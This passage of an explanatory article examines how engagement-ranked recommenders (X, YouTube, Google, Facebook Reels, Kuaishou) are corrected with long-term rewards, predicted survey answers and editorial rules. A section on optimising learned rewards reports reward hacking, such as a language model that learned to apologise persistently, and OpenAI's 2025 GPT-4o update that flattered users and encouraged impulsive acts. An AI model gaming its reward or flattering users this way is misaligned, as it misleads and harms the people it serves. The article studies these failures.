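# Correcting recommender systems trained on engagement: long-term metrics, learned feedback models and editorial constraints

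## How a recommender learns from engagement, and which parts can be changed

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see next from a catalogue too large to browse. The items might be videos on YouTube, posts on Facebook, songs on Spotify or articles on a newspaper's website. Most large recommenders rank items mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement means an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching.

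Platforms have a good commercial reason to rank by engagement. In 2020 researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a roughly chronological feed for three months, and time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites that experiment among the evidence gathered after a workshop with staff from seven platforms. But engagement records a first reaction. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) compares the result to a market that sells apples on looks alone and so fills up with good-looking, bland apples. Platforms and outside researchers have tried several corrections, and judging them requires knowing which part of the software contains the objective.

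### One request, stage by stage

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed, so its system is a convenient example. In the documentation for a May 2026 release, X (2026) describes what happens when a user opens the app.

The system loads the user's recent actions and the list of accounts they follow. The next stage, candidate generation, narrows all posts down to a number that a slower model can examine. One source supplies recent posts from followed accounts. Another searches everyone else's posts using two neural networks. One network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, the other does the same for each post, and the system keeps the posts whose lists best match the user's. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that this stage gathered about 1,700 posts per request in an earlier version of the code, from 2025. Filters remove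 duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by blocked accounts.

A larger model then predicts, for every remaining post, the probability that this user will take each of 15 actions. Most are positive, such as liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post or following its author. Four are negative: marking the post "not interested", and blocking, muting or reporting. Such a model learns from records of past feeds. Each post that a user saw supplies one training example, which includes what the user had done before, what the post was and which actions followed. The data don't record whether the post was worth seeing. Cunningham notes that the best predictors are often simple: how often this user engaged with similar items, and how often other people engaged with this one.

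The system now turns 15 probabilities into one number:

score = Σ (weightᵢ × probability of actionᵢ)

Hostile actions carry negative weights. Changing the weights can reverse a ranking even when the predictions stay the same. In an invented example, post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. If a like and a reply each count as 1, A scores 0.102 and B scores 0.050. But a file accompanying Twitter's 2023 release gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, and with that weighting A scores 0.154 and B scores 0.310. Outsiders can no longer check the real weights, because the 30 ranking weights that Bekavac and Mayer found in the 2025 code were all set to a placeholder of zero and the working values were kept private.

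After scoring posts, X lowers the scores of further posts by the same author so that one person does not fill the feed. The 2025 code also multiplied the score by 0.75 if the user did not follow the author and by another 0.75 if the post was a reply, so a reply from an author the user did not follow kept 56% of its score. The system then sorts the remaining posts, takes the top ones and makes a last check for spam and violence. Reranking means reordering, removing or adding items after a list has been ranked. It can also be done outside the company, for example by a browser extension that reranks a feed the platform has already delivered.

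### Recommendation as reinforcement learning

The weighted score is calculated separately for each item and counts only the user's immediate response. A misleading video that gets a click and makes the user leave annoyed scores the same as a video that gets a click and leads to an hour of viewing the user enjoys. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of choices from the rewards that follow them, can account for these later effects.

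A music feed that Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, model on public streaming data shows the pieces. The *state* is everything the system knows about the user at one moment, here the listening history. The *action* is the track it plays next. The *transition* is the change from one state to the next, once the track and the user's response join the history. The *reward* is a number that scores the response: 1 for a like, plus a tenth of the share of the track that the user heard. The *discount factor*, written γ and set here at 0.9, shrinks rewards that come later. The *policy* is the rule that gives each track a probability of coming next in a given state, and the aim of training is the policy π with the highest expected cumulative reward:

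J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Suppose one track would get a like and a full listen, worth 1.1, but the user would skip the next two tracks. Another would get only a full listen, worth 0.1, but the user would like the next two tracks and hear them to the end. A system that scores only the immediate response plays the first track. Over three tracks, however, the first choice is worth 1.1 and the second is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1.1, or about 1.98.

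Papers in this field often refer to "long-term satisfaction", and the discount factor is a good check on how long that term is. At 0.9, a like that comes ten tracks later counts for about a third as much as a like now, and in this music feed the sum stops when the session ends, so the long term is an evening at most. Reinforcement learning also doesn't change what counts as good, because a policy that maximises cumulative watch time is still maximising engagement, only over a longer period.

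### Learning from an older policy's logs

REINFORCE is one of the standard methods for training a policy, and Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, adapted it to YouTube's catalogue of millions of videos. The update is:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, aₜ is the item recommended in state sₜ, and Rₜ is the total discounted reward from that moment on. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to shift θ to make this item more probable in this state. The update makes each recommendation more likely in proportion to Rₜ.

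The formula holds only if the policy being trained made the recommendations, which is not the case on a large platform. YouTube collected its data in batches several hours apart, and much of it came from other recommenders. Suppose that in some state the old system showed a cooking video 30% of the time and a chess video 3% of the time, and that users enjoyed both equally. The logs would then contain ten successes for cooking for every one for chess, and plain REINFORCE would push the new policy towards cooking only because the old system showed it more often.

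Importance weighting removes the distortion by multiplying each logged example in training by π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ), the probability that the new policy, π, would recommend the item divided by the probability that the old policy, β, did. Dividing by 30% for the cooking video and 3% for the other item cancels the advantage the cooking video got from being recommended more often.

An exact correction multiplies this ratio by the ratios for every later step in the sequence. If each ratio were 3, ten steps would give a weight of 59,049, and a single lucky session could outweigh the rest of the data. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only the ratio for the current recommendation and accepted a small bias. They also had to estimate β with an extra output on the same network, because they didn't control many of the systems that had made the logged recommendations.

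Matveev and colleagues trained their policy with and without the correction. Their preferred estimate of reward per session was 0.631 with weights covering up to ten steps, 0.625 with a single ratio and 0.613 with none. A simpler model, trained only to predict the next track that a user would like or finish, reached 0.618. The correction thus raised the estimated reward by two or three per cent, but all these figures come from old logs rather than tests with live users. The estimates are also unreliable. A method that relied on importance weights alone put the new policy at 1.47, although the logged sessions averaged 0.59. *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems* (Liang and Vlassis, 2022) avoids the ratios by improving a lower bound on the expected reward, an approach that suits services that already have a decent policy and update it often.

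Many deployed recommenders do none of this and rank by weighted predictions. Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, wrote that most practical systems estimated only the immediate response. Newer systems described as using reinforcement learning can differ less from these than their descriptions suggest. Matveev and colleagues judge that two recent deployments, OneRec and OxygenREC, in effect learn to agree with an existing ranking model and do not optimise long-term reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that YouTube's REINFORCE policy was one of many candidate generators. Other models still did the ranking.

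### Four outcomes that can come apart

Suppose a user opens a video app every evening and watches for three hours, until one in the morning. Engagement is high. Retention, which is whether and how often a user comes back to the service, is also high, at seven active days out of seven. Satisfaction, meaning what users say about an item or a service when asked, looks good too, since this user gives most of the videos four or five stars. But the user's wellbeing looks poor, because they sleep five hours a night and are tired throughout the working day. Wellbeing is how a person's life or mood is going, measured by questions that are not about the service.

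Now suppose the app stops playing the next video automatically at midnight. Engagement drops by a third. The user still comes back every day and rates the videos highly, and sleeps an hour longer. A company that tracked only engagement, daily visits and ratings would record a loss and no gain, because it didn't measure sleep.

Measured satisfaction also depends on the survey question. In an item-level survey, which covers one item just seen, this user would answer positively. In a user-level survey, which covers the experience as a whole, or attitudes or wellbeing, the same person might well say that the app takes up too many evenings.

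### What a platform maximises

The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" can mean four things, which Cunningham and colleagues separate as follows.

| Level | What it covers | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Totals for the whole company or a team | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that break the rules |
| Holdout goal | The difference, usually over 6 to 12 months, between users who got a team's changes and a random group kept on the old system | Change in daily active users, items seen, quality |
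| Launch test | The difference in an experiment of one or two weeks that informs the decision to release a feature | Change in clicks, items seen, quality |
| Ranking formula | The score that orders items for one user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

The measures used at different levels often conflict. Cunningham writes that executives care most about daily active users and would give up a good deal of engagement to gain more of them, while individual teams chase short-term engagement mainly because it is easier to measure. There is also no agreed method for finding the ranking weights that would maximise retention. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and ordinary usage data mixes the effect of the ranking with differences between users. Wellbeing is not a typical measure at any of the four levels.

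### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube's recommender maximised views until the company changed its objective in 2012, and the episode shows how the levels can diverge. Cristos Goodrow, then YouTube's engineering director, gave an example in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone looking for footage of a fight would click on a picture of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the punch, and try another video. The system counted each of those clicks as a success.

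On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Views fell by about 20% in a day, but just as many people kept visiting and watch time rose. A launch test judged on views would have rejected the change. In its 2012 post *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that it now favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever the viewer watched next. Cunningham and colleagues also report a long-term increase in retention. All of these findings come from YouTube's own account, and it published no comparison group.

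The change swapped one kind of engagement for another. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, and longer viewing also left more room for advertisements. By 2021 Goodrow had qualified that inference, writing in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a post on YouTube's blog, that "not all watchtime is equal" and mentioning that he had stayed up late watching random videos. By then the company had begun asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". This measure is an improvement on raw minutes, but it would still count videos that kept a viewer up too late if the viewer rated them highly.

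### Where a correction can act

Corrections to an engagement objective come in three kinds, and each changes a different part of the machinery.

With long-term metrics, the recommender is rewarded when a user returns next week or keeps up a habit for two months. Designers change the reward and the discount factor or, in a simpler system, the weights in the score. This is difficult because the outcome arrives long after the recommendation, and hundreds of other recommendations also influenced it. Designers therefore often reward a surrogate, an early behaviour that predicts the later outcome.

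To build a learned feedback model, the platform surveys a small sample of users, trains a model on their answers, and uses it to predict how every user would answer about every item. The platform then includes these predictions in the score alongside predicted clicks and likes, or makes them part of the reward, as Google does. The predictions can be weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between its predictions and real answers was typically about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match.

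Editorial constraints override the system's predictions without changing them. People decide what the service should show or hold back, and the system applies their decision by removing candidates, scaling down scores, reserving places during reranking, or maximising engagement only within a fixed limit. They often express this decision as a quality score, a rating of an item that does not depend on who views it.

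YouTube's recommender uses both predicted survey responses and editorial demotion, and the two can conflict. Goodrow wrote that YouTube does not want to recommend a video claiming that the Earth is flat, even though a viewer may report being very satisfied with it.

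## Google: a reward that includes predicted survey answers

A team at Google added predicted survey answers to the reward of a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, so that it would favour viewing that people say they found satisfying. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this with live users on a large, unnamed commercial platform. A 2025 conference version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, gives the same figures.

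The platform already used a REINFORCE policy to propose items, with a reward that counted only engagement. The platform also surveyed users, asking them to rate an item from their recent history on a scale of one to five. The team's user studies indicated that users who gave a four or a five were satisfied.

The team compared more than two million of these ratings with how much of each item the user had finished. Items with higher ratings had higher median completion, but ratings still varied widely among items completed to the same extent, so completion alone isn't enough to tell which items satisfied users. Likes and dismissals could supply some of the missing information, but most users don't press those buttons.

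Users answer about 2% of surveys, and asking about every item would annoy them, so the platform gets roughly one survey answer for thousands of engagement signals. If the reward included survey answers only where they existed, the policy would still learn from engagement alone on nearly every recommendation. The team therefore trained a model to predict the missing answers.

### One network with two outputs

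The survey-prediction model and the policy share a neural network. The shared part condenses the user's history and details such as the time of day and the device into a list of numbers called the user state. Each item has its own list of numbers. Two outputs, called heads, use these numbers. The policy head recommends items as before. The survey-prediction head combines the user state with one item's numbers to estimate the probability that the user would give that item four or five stars.

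Sharing a network between the two heads makes sense because engagement records are plentiful and survey answers are few. The network can learn useful descriptions of users and items from the engagement records, and then needs the survey answers only to learn how those descriptions relate to ratings.

Because the survey-prediction head and the policy share part of the network, a small, odd batch of survey answers could also distort the descriptions that the policy relies on. A neural network learns by passing an error signal, called the gradient, backwards through its layers and adjusting the numbers in them. The team stopped the gradient where the survey-prediction head joins the shared part, so survey errors adjust only the head's own layers. The drawback is that the shared descriptions never improve from survey answers.

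Most answers are favourable, so a model that predicted satisfaction for every item would usually be right. The team therefore gave ratings of one, two or three stars extra weight in training. Weights of 3 and 5 worked best on ratings held back for testing, and much larger weights made the predictions less accurate. The extra weight also makes the model underestimate how satisfied users are. If 75 of 100 answers are favourable and each of the other 25 counts three times, the two groups have equal weight in training. The team corrected for this by rescaling the predictions to match the real proportions.

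The policy first trained on engagement alone, because an untrained head's poor predictions would corrupt the reward. The team added the predicted ratings only once the head had learned to make them.

On held-back ratings, an item's identity predicted its rating better than the time the user had spent on it, and combining the two was considerably better than using identity alone. The user state, without any item information, did as well as all the item information together. The head may therefore partly learn which users give generous ratings, and this matters for how the reward uses its predictions.

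### Multiplication and the threshold

The reward for a recommendation is the engagement it produced multiplied by a satisfaction term:

reward = engagement × f(p)

Here p is the predicted probability that the user was satisfied. The simplest version sets f(p) to p. The version that worked best does this only when p is above 0.75 and otherwise sets f(p) to zero.

In a hypothetical example, one video keeps a user watching for 10 minutes and has a 0.6 probability of satisfying them, while another keeps the same user watching for 6 minutes and has a 0.9 probability.

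| Reward | 10 minutes, p = 0.6 | 6 minutes, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Engagement × p | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Engagement × p² | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Engagement × p, with a threshold of 0.75 | 0 | 5.4 |

Plain multiplication narrows the gap but still favours the longer, less satisfying video. In live tests it reduced unsatisfying engagement, but satisfying engagement did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The threshold worked clearly better. Raising p to a power above 1 helped plain multiplication slightly but made no significant difference when combined with the threshold.

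REINFORCE's updates are proportional to the reward, which helps to explain the result. Under plain multiplication, the update for a mediocre video that people watch for a long time still raises its probability of being recommended. A reward of zero produces no such increase, and the video's probability falls as those of other videos rise. The policy never receives a negative reward for a video that users disliked.

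Watching time can still dominate the reward above the threshold. A 30-minute video with a prediction of 0.76 gets a reward of 22.8, while a 10-minute video with a prediction of 0.95 gets 9.5. The policy could also learn little from users who give low ratings to nearly everything, because the head may predict scores below 0.75 for most of what they watch. The published results do not report harsh and generous raters separately.

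### The live test

The experiment ran for more than a month on a fixed, randomly chosen group of users. The control group got recommendations from the REINFORCE policy with the engagement-only reward, and the test group from the policy with the new reward. The other candidate generators and the final ranking model were the same for both groups. The new policy trained throughout on interactions less than a day old.

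| Measure | Change | How the platform obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% | Engagement combined with a predicted rating |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% | Engagement combined with a predicted rating |
| Five-star answers | +0.48% | Survey |
| One- and two-star answers | −1.89% | Survey |
| Likes | +0.53% | User action |
| Dislikes | −1.11% | User action |
| Dismissals | −3.03% | User action |

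These changes are small. For every 10,000 five-star answers in the control group, the test group would have 10,048, and for every 1,000 answers of one or two stars, it would have 981. But the team changed only one of several sources of candidates, and the ranking model could reject any candidate from that source. Putting the same reward into the ranking model could have a larger effect, which the experiment did not estimate.

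The headline measure, satisfied engagement, is itself a model's prediction, which the team used because real survey answers cover so few views. The model that produces it is separate from the survey-prediction head and has a different design and inputs, but both predict survey answers and could make the same mistakes. In live tests, predicting whether a user was satisfied worked better than predicting the number of stars, and the team suspected this was because it more closely matched how the measuring model was trained. This suggests that a method can do better on this measure by resembling the model that calculates it.

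The real survey answers moved in the same direction, although the paper gives no significance test for them. The strongest evidence is the statistically significant change in likes, dislikes and dismissals, which the survey-prediction head did not use as inputs or targets. Users in the test group rejected fewer of the items they saw.

Users may not have watched less overall. If we assume that four-fifths of engagement was satisfying to begin with, a 0.23% rise in satisfying engagement and a 0.93% fall in the rest would almost exactly cancel. Users would then have replaced a little of their worse viewing with better viewing.

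### Who answers the survey

People choose whether to answer a survey, and satisfied people answer more often. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020), by a Google team with some of the same members, found in a large set of survey data that the response rate rose with the rating. Suppose 1,000 satisfied and 1,000 dissatisfied viewers receive a survey, and 3% of the satisfied viewers and 1% of the dissatisfied ones answer. The platform gets 30 good ratings and 10 bad ones, so satisfaction appears to be 75% when it is really 50%.

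*Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, a 2018 study of a customer chat service, provides similar evidence. It used the chat logs to predict how people who left no rating had felt, and concluded that most of them had probably been dissatisfied.

The 2020 team corrected for differing response rates with a method related to the importance weighting that corrects for an older policy's logs. An extra head predicts how likely each survey was to get an answer, and training weights each answer by the inverse of that probability. In the example, each good rating would count about 33 times and each bad one 100 times, which restores 1,000 of each. When the team tested the corrected predictions in a live ranking system, unsatisfying engagement fell overall. It fell most among the users who answered surveys least often and rose slightly among those who answered most often.

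The correction works only if the data about the user, the item and the context reveal who is likely to answer. If two viewers look identical in the data and only the happy one responds, the weights can't correct for the difference. The team also capped the weights so that a few rare answers would not dominate, which leaves some of the bias in place. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of weighting at TikTok, where the ranking score adds predicted survey answers to its other terms rather than multiplying by them. After they launched their survey model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

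The two papers on Google's reward do not describe a correction of this kind. Giving low ratings extra weight does not replace it, because the team then rescaled the predictions to match the proportions among respondents. A prediction of 0.75 therefore means that about three-quarters of *respondents* would be satisfied. With the hypothetical response rates above, a video that disappointed half its viewers would be right at the threshold.

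Random assignment does not remove this bias from the live results either, because users in both groups still choose whether to answer (*User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, 2019). If new recommendations make satisfied users more willing to answer, the number of five-star answers can rise even if nobody is more satisfied. The survey also covers only items that people chose to consume, and its results depend on the wording of the question, which differs on other platforms.

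### The comparison with language models

Developers of language models use a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People look at two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The full objective is:

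maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the trained policy, π, have moved from those of the reference model, π_ref, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

Both methods use a model to extend a small number of human judgements to cases that nobody judged. A language model can write text unlike anything the human judges saw, and the reward model still has to score it. Google's policy, by contrast, can only choose items from a catalogue, and its reward scores only items that users consumed. The reward multiplies predicted satisfaction by actual engagement, so a video with an inflated prediction gets no reward if nobody watches it. The reward doesn't penalize the policy for moving away from a reference policy, but the separate ranking model limits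 how much any change can affect users.

At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, Li, He and colleagues (2026) borrowed more directly from language-model training in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. Kuaishou attaches a survey to about 0.5% of views, and users answer fewer than 2% of those surveys, or less than one per 10,000 views. The team used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without first learning a reward from them. Each pair held an item the user had called satisfying and one the user had rated lower. The team replaced the method's fixed reference model with a small network that kept learning from new survey answers.

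In a seven-day live test in two parts of Kuaishou, satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%, and watch time rose by 0.56% and 0.46%. In offline tests, the method also ranked items by survey answers more accurately than a rebuilt version of what appears to be Google's approach. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.373 against 0.348 in one part of the service and 0.378 against 0.355 in the other.

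### Optimising a learned reward too hard

A policy trained against a reward model tends to exploit the model's errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward can be accurate on average while the policy concentrates on the cases the reward overestimates. For example, suppose 1,000 videos would each satisfy 70% of viewers, and the survey-prediction head rates 100 of them 0.1 too high, 100 of them 0.1 too low and the rest correctly. Its average error is zero, but with a threshold of 0.75, only the 100 overrated videos receive any reward.

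In an experiment in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The language model trained with it began apologising persistently, and training collapsed.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. When they optimised against the smaller models, the true reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

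They fitted a formula to the simplest form of optimisation, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score:

true reward = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β (unrelated to the penalty above) sets how quickly errors reduce that rate. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and falls back to its starting value of zero when d is 10. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d × (α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

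Reward models trained on more data were safer to optimise, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In these experiments, the commonly used KL penalty worked like stopping early and gave no higher true reward for a given distance from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings.

How much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support is a question that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answered with a proof and experiments. The achievable gain grows roughly with

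√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has nothing left to draw on. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy: going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 22%. The result concerns pairs of responses, so it does not transfer exactly to star ratings. It does suggest that a platform with few survey answers should be careful about how hard it pursues them.

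Recommenders show similar failures. In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025), learned rewards diverged from measured ranking accuracy during training, while a simple rule-based reward stayed in line with it. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues trained a language model to recommend Amazon beauty products, using a reward from a fixed model of past purchasing behaviour. Across 15,750 test users, the number of different products ranked first fell from 1,317 to 837, while accuracy barely changed. Increasing the KL penalty tenfold raised the number only to 847.

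This happened partly because the policy could raise its reward by favoring products with high average scores across all users, regardless of who was asking. When the researchers subtracted that average, the number of different products in first place rose to 1,830, and accuracy fell slightly. Their reward did not use surveys, and their tests used old data. Still, a survey-prediction head could have the same weakness if some videos get high predictions for nearly everyone. Satisfaction averages like those in Google's test would not show that the selection had narrowed.

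The remedies in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) include keeping the policy close to cases the data cover and limiting how much reward any one quality can earn. Google's formula limits the reward from satisfaction, since p cannot exceed 1, but not the reward from engagement. The live test showed no sign of over-optimisation, because real ratings improved along with predicted ones, but the reported results cover only one final setting over little more than a month. Finding the point at which the true reward starts to fall would require raising the influence of predicted satisfaction in steps and checking real answers at each step.

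Better predictions would not help where users' feedback rewards the wrong behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together had probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small live test had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

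Google likewise used survey answers both to train its policy and to evaluate the result, and it did not measure wellbeing. A viewer who loses sleep watching videos they rate highly would count as a success on every measure in the experiment.

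## Facebook Reels: choosing which question to ask users

Google's reward depended on a star rating, but a platform can ask about a video in many other ways. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has asked viewers of short videos at least three different questions. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), all from Meta, compared these questions in *Retentive Relevance*, using a large video feed they do not name.

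| Subject | What Meta asked | Answers collected |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 |
| Worth | "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 |
| Return | How likely the viewer was "to return to [Platform] to view more posts like this" | 63,708 |

Each question had five possible answers, and a viewer could reasonably answer the three questions very differently. Someone who learns from a video how to fix a dripping tap might say it was completely worth their time but matched their interests only a little, and have no reason to come back for more.

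### Does the video match your interests?

In January 2026 Meta described a model that predicts how users would answer the interest question, which it uses on Facebook Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. To collect survey data, Meta asks the question in randomly selected viewing sessions and gets thousands of answers a day. It reduces the five-point answers to yes or no and weights them to correct for uneven sampling and for differences in who responds.

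A small model then learns to predict the answer. Its inputs include the main Facebook ranking model's predictions of what the viewer will do, details of the video, and the viewer's past behaviour. Like Google's survey-prediction head, it uses what a larger model has learned from engagement.

Meta previously inferred interests with a simple rule. The new model raised accuracy, the share of videos classified correctly, from 59.5% to 71.5%. Precision, the share of predicted matches that viewers confirmed, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches that the model found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%.

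These figures are consistent with each other if about 39% of the surveyed videos matched the viewer's interests. Among 1,000 such videos, the old rule would have labelled about 369 as matches, about 178 of them correctly, while the new model would label about 411 as matches, about 260 of them correctly. The old rule was a weak baseline, since predicting "no match" for every video would have been correct about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rule.

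Facebook gives videos with high predicted interest a modest boost in the final ranking and demotes those with low predicted interest. It also uses the predictions earlier, to revise its profile of each user's interests and to train the models that find candidates. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta reported that retention improved too, but its announcement didn't give a figure for this, the length of the test or any margins of error.

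The rise in high ratings is about eleven times the rise in five-star answers at Google, although Google changed only one source of candidates and asked a different question. Meta also appears to have judged the model by the same question whose answers it was trained to predict. The test therefore supports the claim that Facebook can find more videos that match people's interests, but it does not show that those videos are good for the viewer. Someone trying to give up gambling could truthfully say that a betting video matches their interests.

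Meta has not published how much weight the prediction carries. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a public summary updated ten months before the announcement, listed some of the significant predictions used for ranking. The list included predictions of whether a user would share a video, watch it for more than 30 seconds or click "Show less", but no predictions of survey answers.

### Will you come back for more?

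The interest and worth questions concern the video a person has just seen. Bakhshi and colleagues wanted a question about what the person would do next, and called what it measures Retentive Relevance. They drew on the psychological theory of planned behaviour, in which people's intentions predict their actions. Before the main survey, they interviewed eight people in the United States for half an hour each to check that the wording made sense. Seven consistently distinguished the return question from the other two.

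The team surveyed users in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. The survey appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones viewers had skipped. Li and colleagues explain that Kuaishou, by contrast, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after a viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Its survey therefore misses most videos that people reject at once.

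To correct for non-response, Bakhshi and colleagues used age, region, time on the platform and level of activity to estimate each user's probability of answering. They then weighted the answers so that respondents resembled the wider group, with every difference in these characteristics below 0.1 standard deviations. Like Google's correction, this can balance only what the platform records, and a user who is growing tired of the app may be less likely both to answer the survey and to return.

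Answers to the return question had a correlation of 0.63 with answers to the worth question (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.65) and 0.58 with answers to the interest question (0.56 to 0.60). An October 2025 preprint by Bakhshi and colleagues gave the same correlations with intervals of 0.71 to 0.75 and 0.66 to 0.70. Those intervals were wrong, because neither contained its estimate, and the conference version corrected them.

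The relationship also depended on the subject of the video. For learning, motivation and do-it-yourself videos, the return answers correlated more strongly with the worth answers (0.69 on average) than with the interest answers (0.55). For celebrity, technology and fashion videos, they correlated more strongly with the interest answers (0.65) than with the worth answers (0.51).

### Predicting who returns the next day

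The researchers then tested which of the three answers best helped predict whether a viewer would return the next day, counting a return only if the viewer watched more than a minimal number of recommended videos. Their starting model combined many decision trees and used the viewer's activity from the past 28 days and the same day, their response to the video, details of the video, and the viewer's age group and time on the platform. They added the answer to one survey question at a time.

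| Information used | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| With worth answer | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| With interest answer | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |
| With return answer | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |

AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen person who returned higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the answer about returning produced a statistically significant improvement. Among users with little history, answering "very likely" raised the predicted probability of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

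A question about returning should predict whether people return, but a single answer about a single video improved the prediction by a surprising amount. Someone who answers "very likely" may already plan to open the app tomorrow, whatever they thought of the video. The starting model accounted for past activity, which should remove much of the effect of habit, but it had no record of people's plans.

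A recommender has to choose between videos for the same person. If the answer mainly describes the viewer, it raises every video's score equally and leaves their order unchanged. Comparing several answers from the same viewer about different videos would show how much of the gain comes from the videos, but the published results do not include that comparison.

### From an answer to a ranking

Since most videos have no survey answer, the team trained another model to predict one. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability:

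p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of their learned weights, b is a constant, and the function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The inputs include predicted engagement, recent engagement rates, details of the video and signs of negative feedback. The team counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive answers and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as negative. It left out neutral answers because including them made the model less accurate.

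Bakhshi and colleagues valued the return answers partly because engagement carried little information about them, yet the model has to predict those answers largely from engagement. The improvement from 78% to 83% came from real answers, but the ranking system almost always has to use predicted ones.

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predicted answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' real answers, which means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in answers. They can still be useful across a large catalogue. If a recommender chose videos whose predictions were one standard deviation above average, the real answers would be about 0.2 standard deviations above average. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some users and subjects than for others, so a gain on cat videos might not carry over to politics.

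The ranking system adjusts each video's existing score as follows:

final score = existing score + boost − demotion

boost = α if p > 0.76, otherwise 0

demotion = β × (0.38 − p) if p < 0.38, otherwise 0

The platform chooses α and β. With invented values of 0.05 for α and 0.5 for β, videos with predictions of 0.80 and 0.95 would each gain 0.05. A video at 0.50 would keep its score, one at 0.30 would lose 0.04, and one at 0.10 would lose 0.14.

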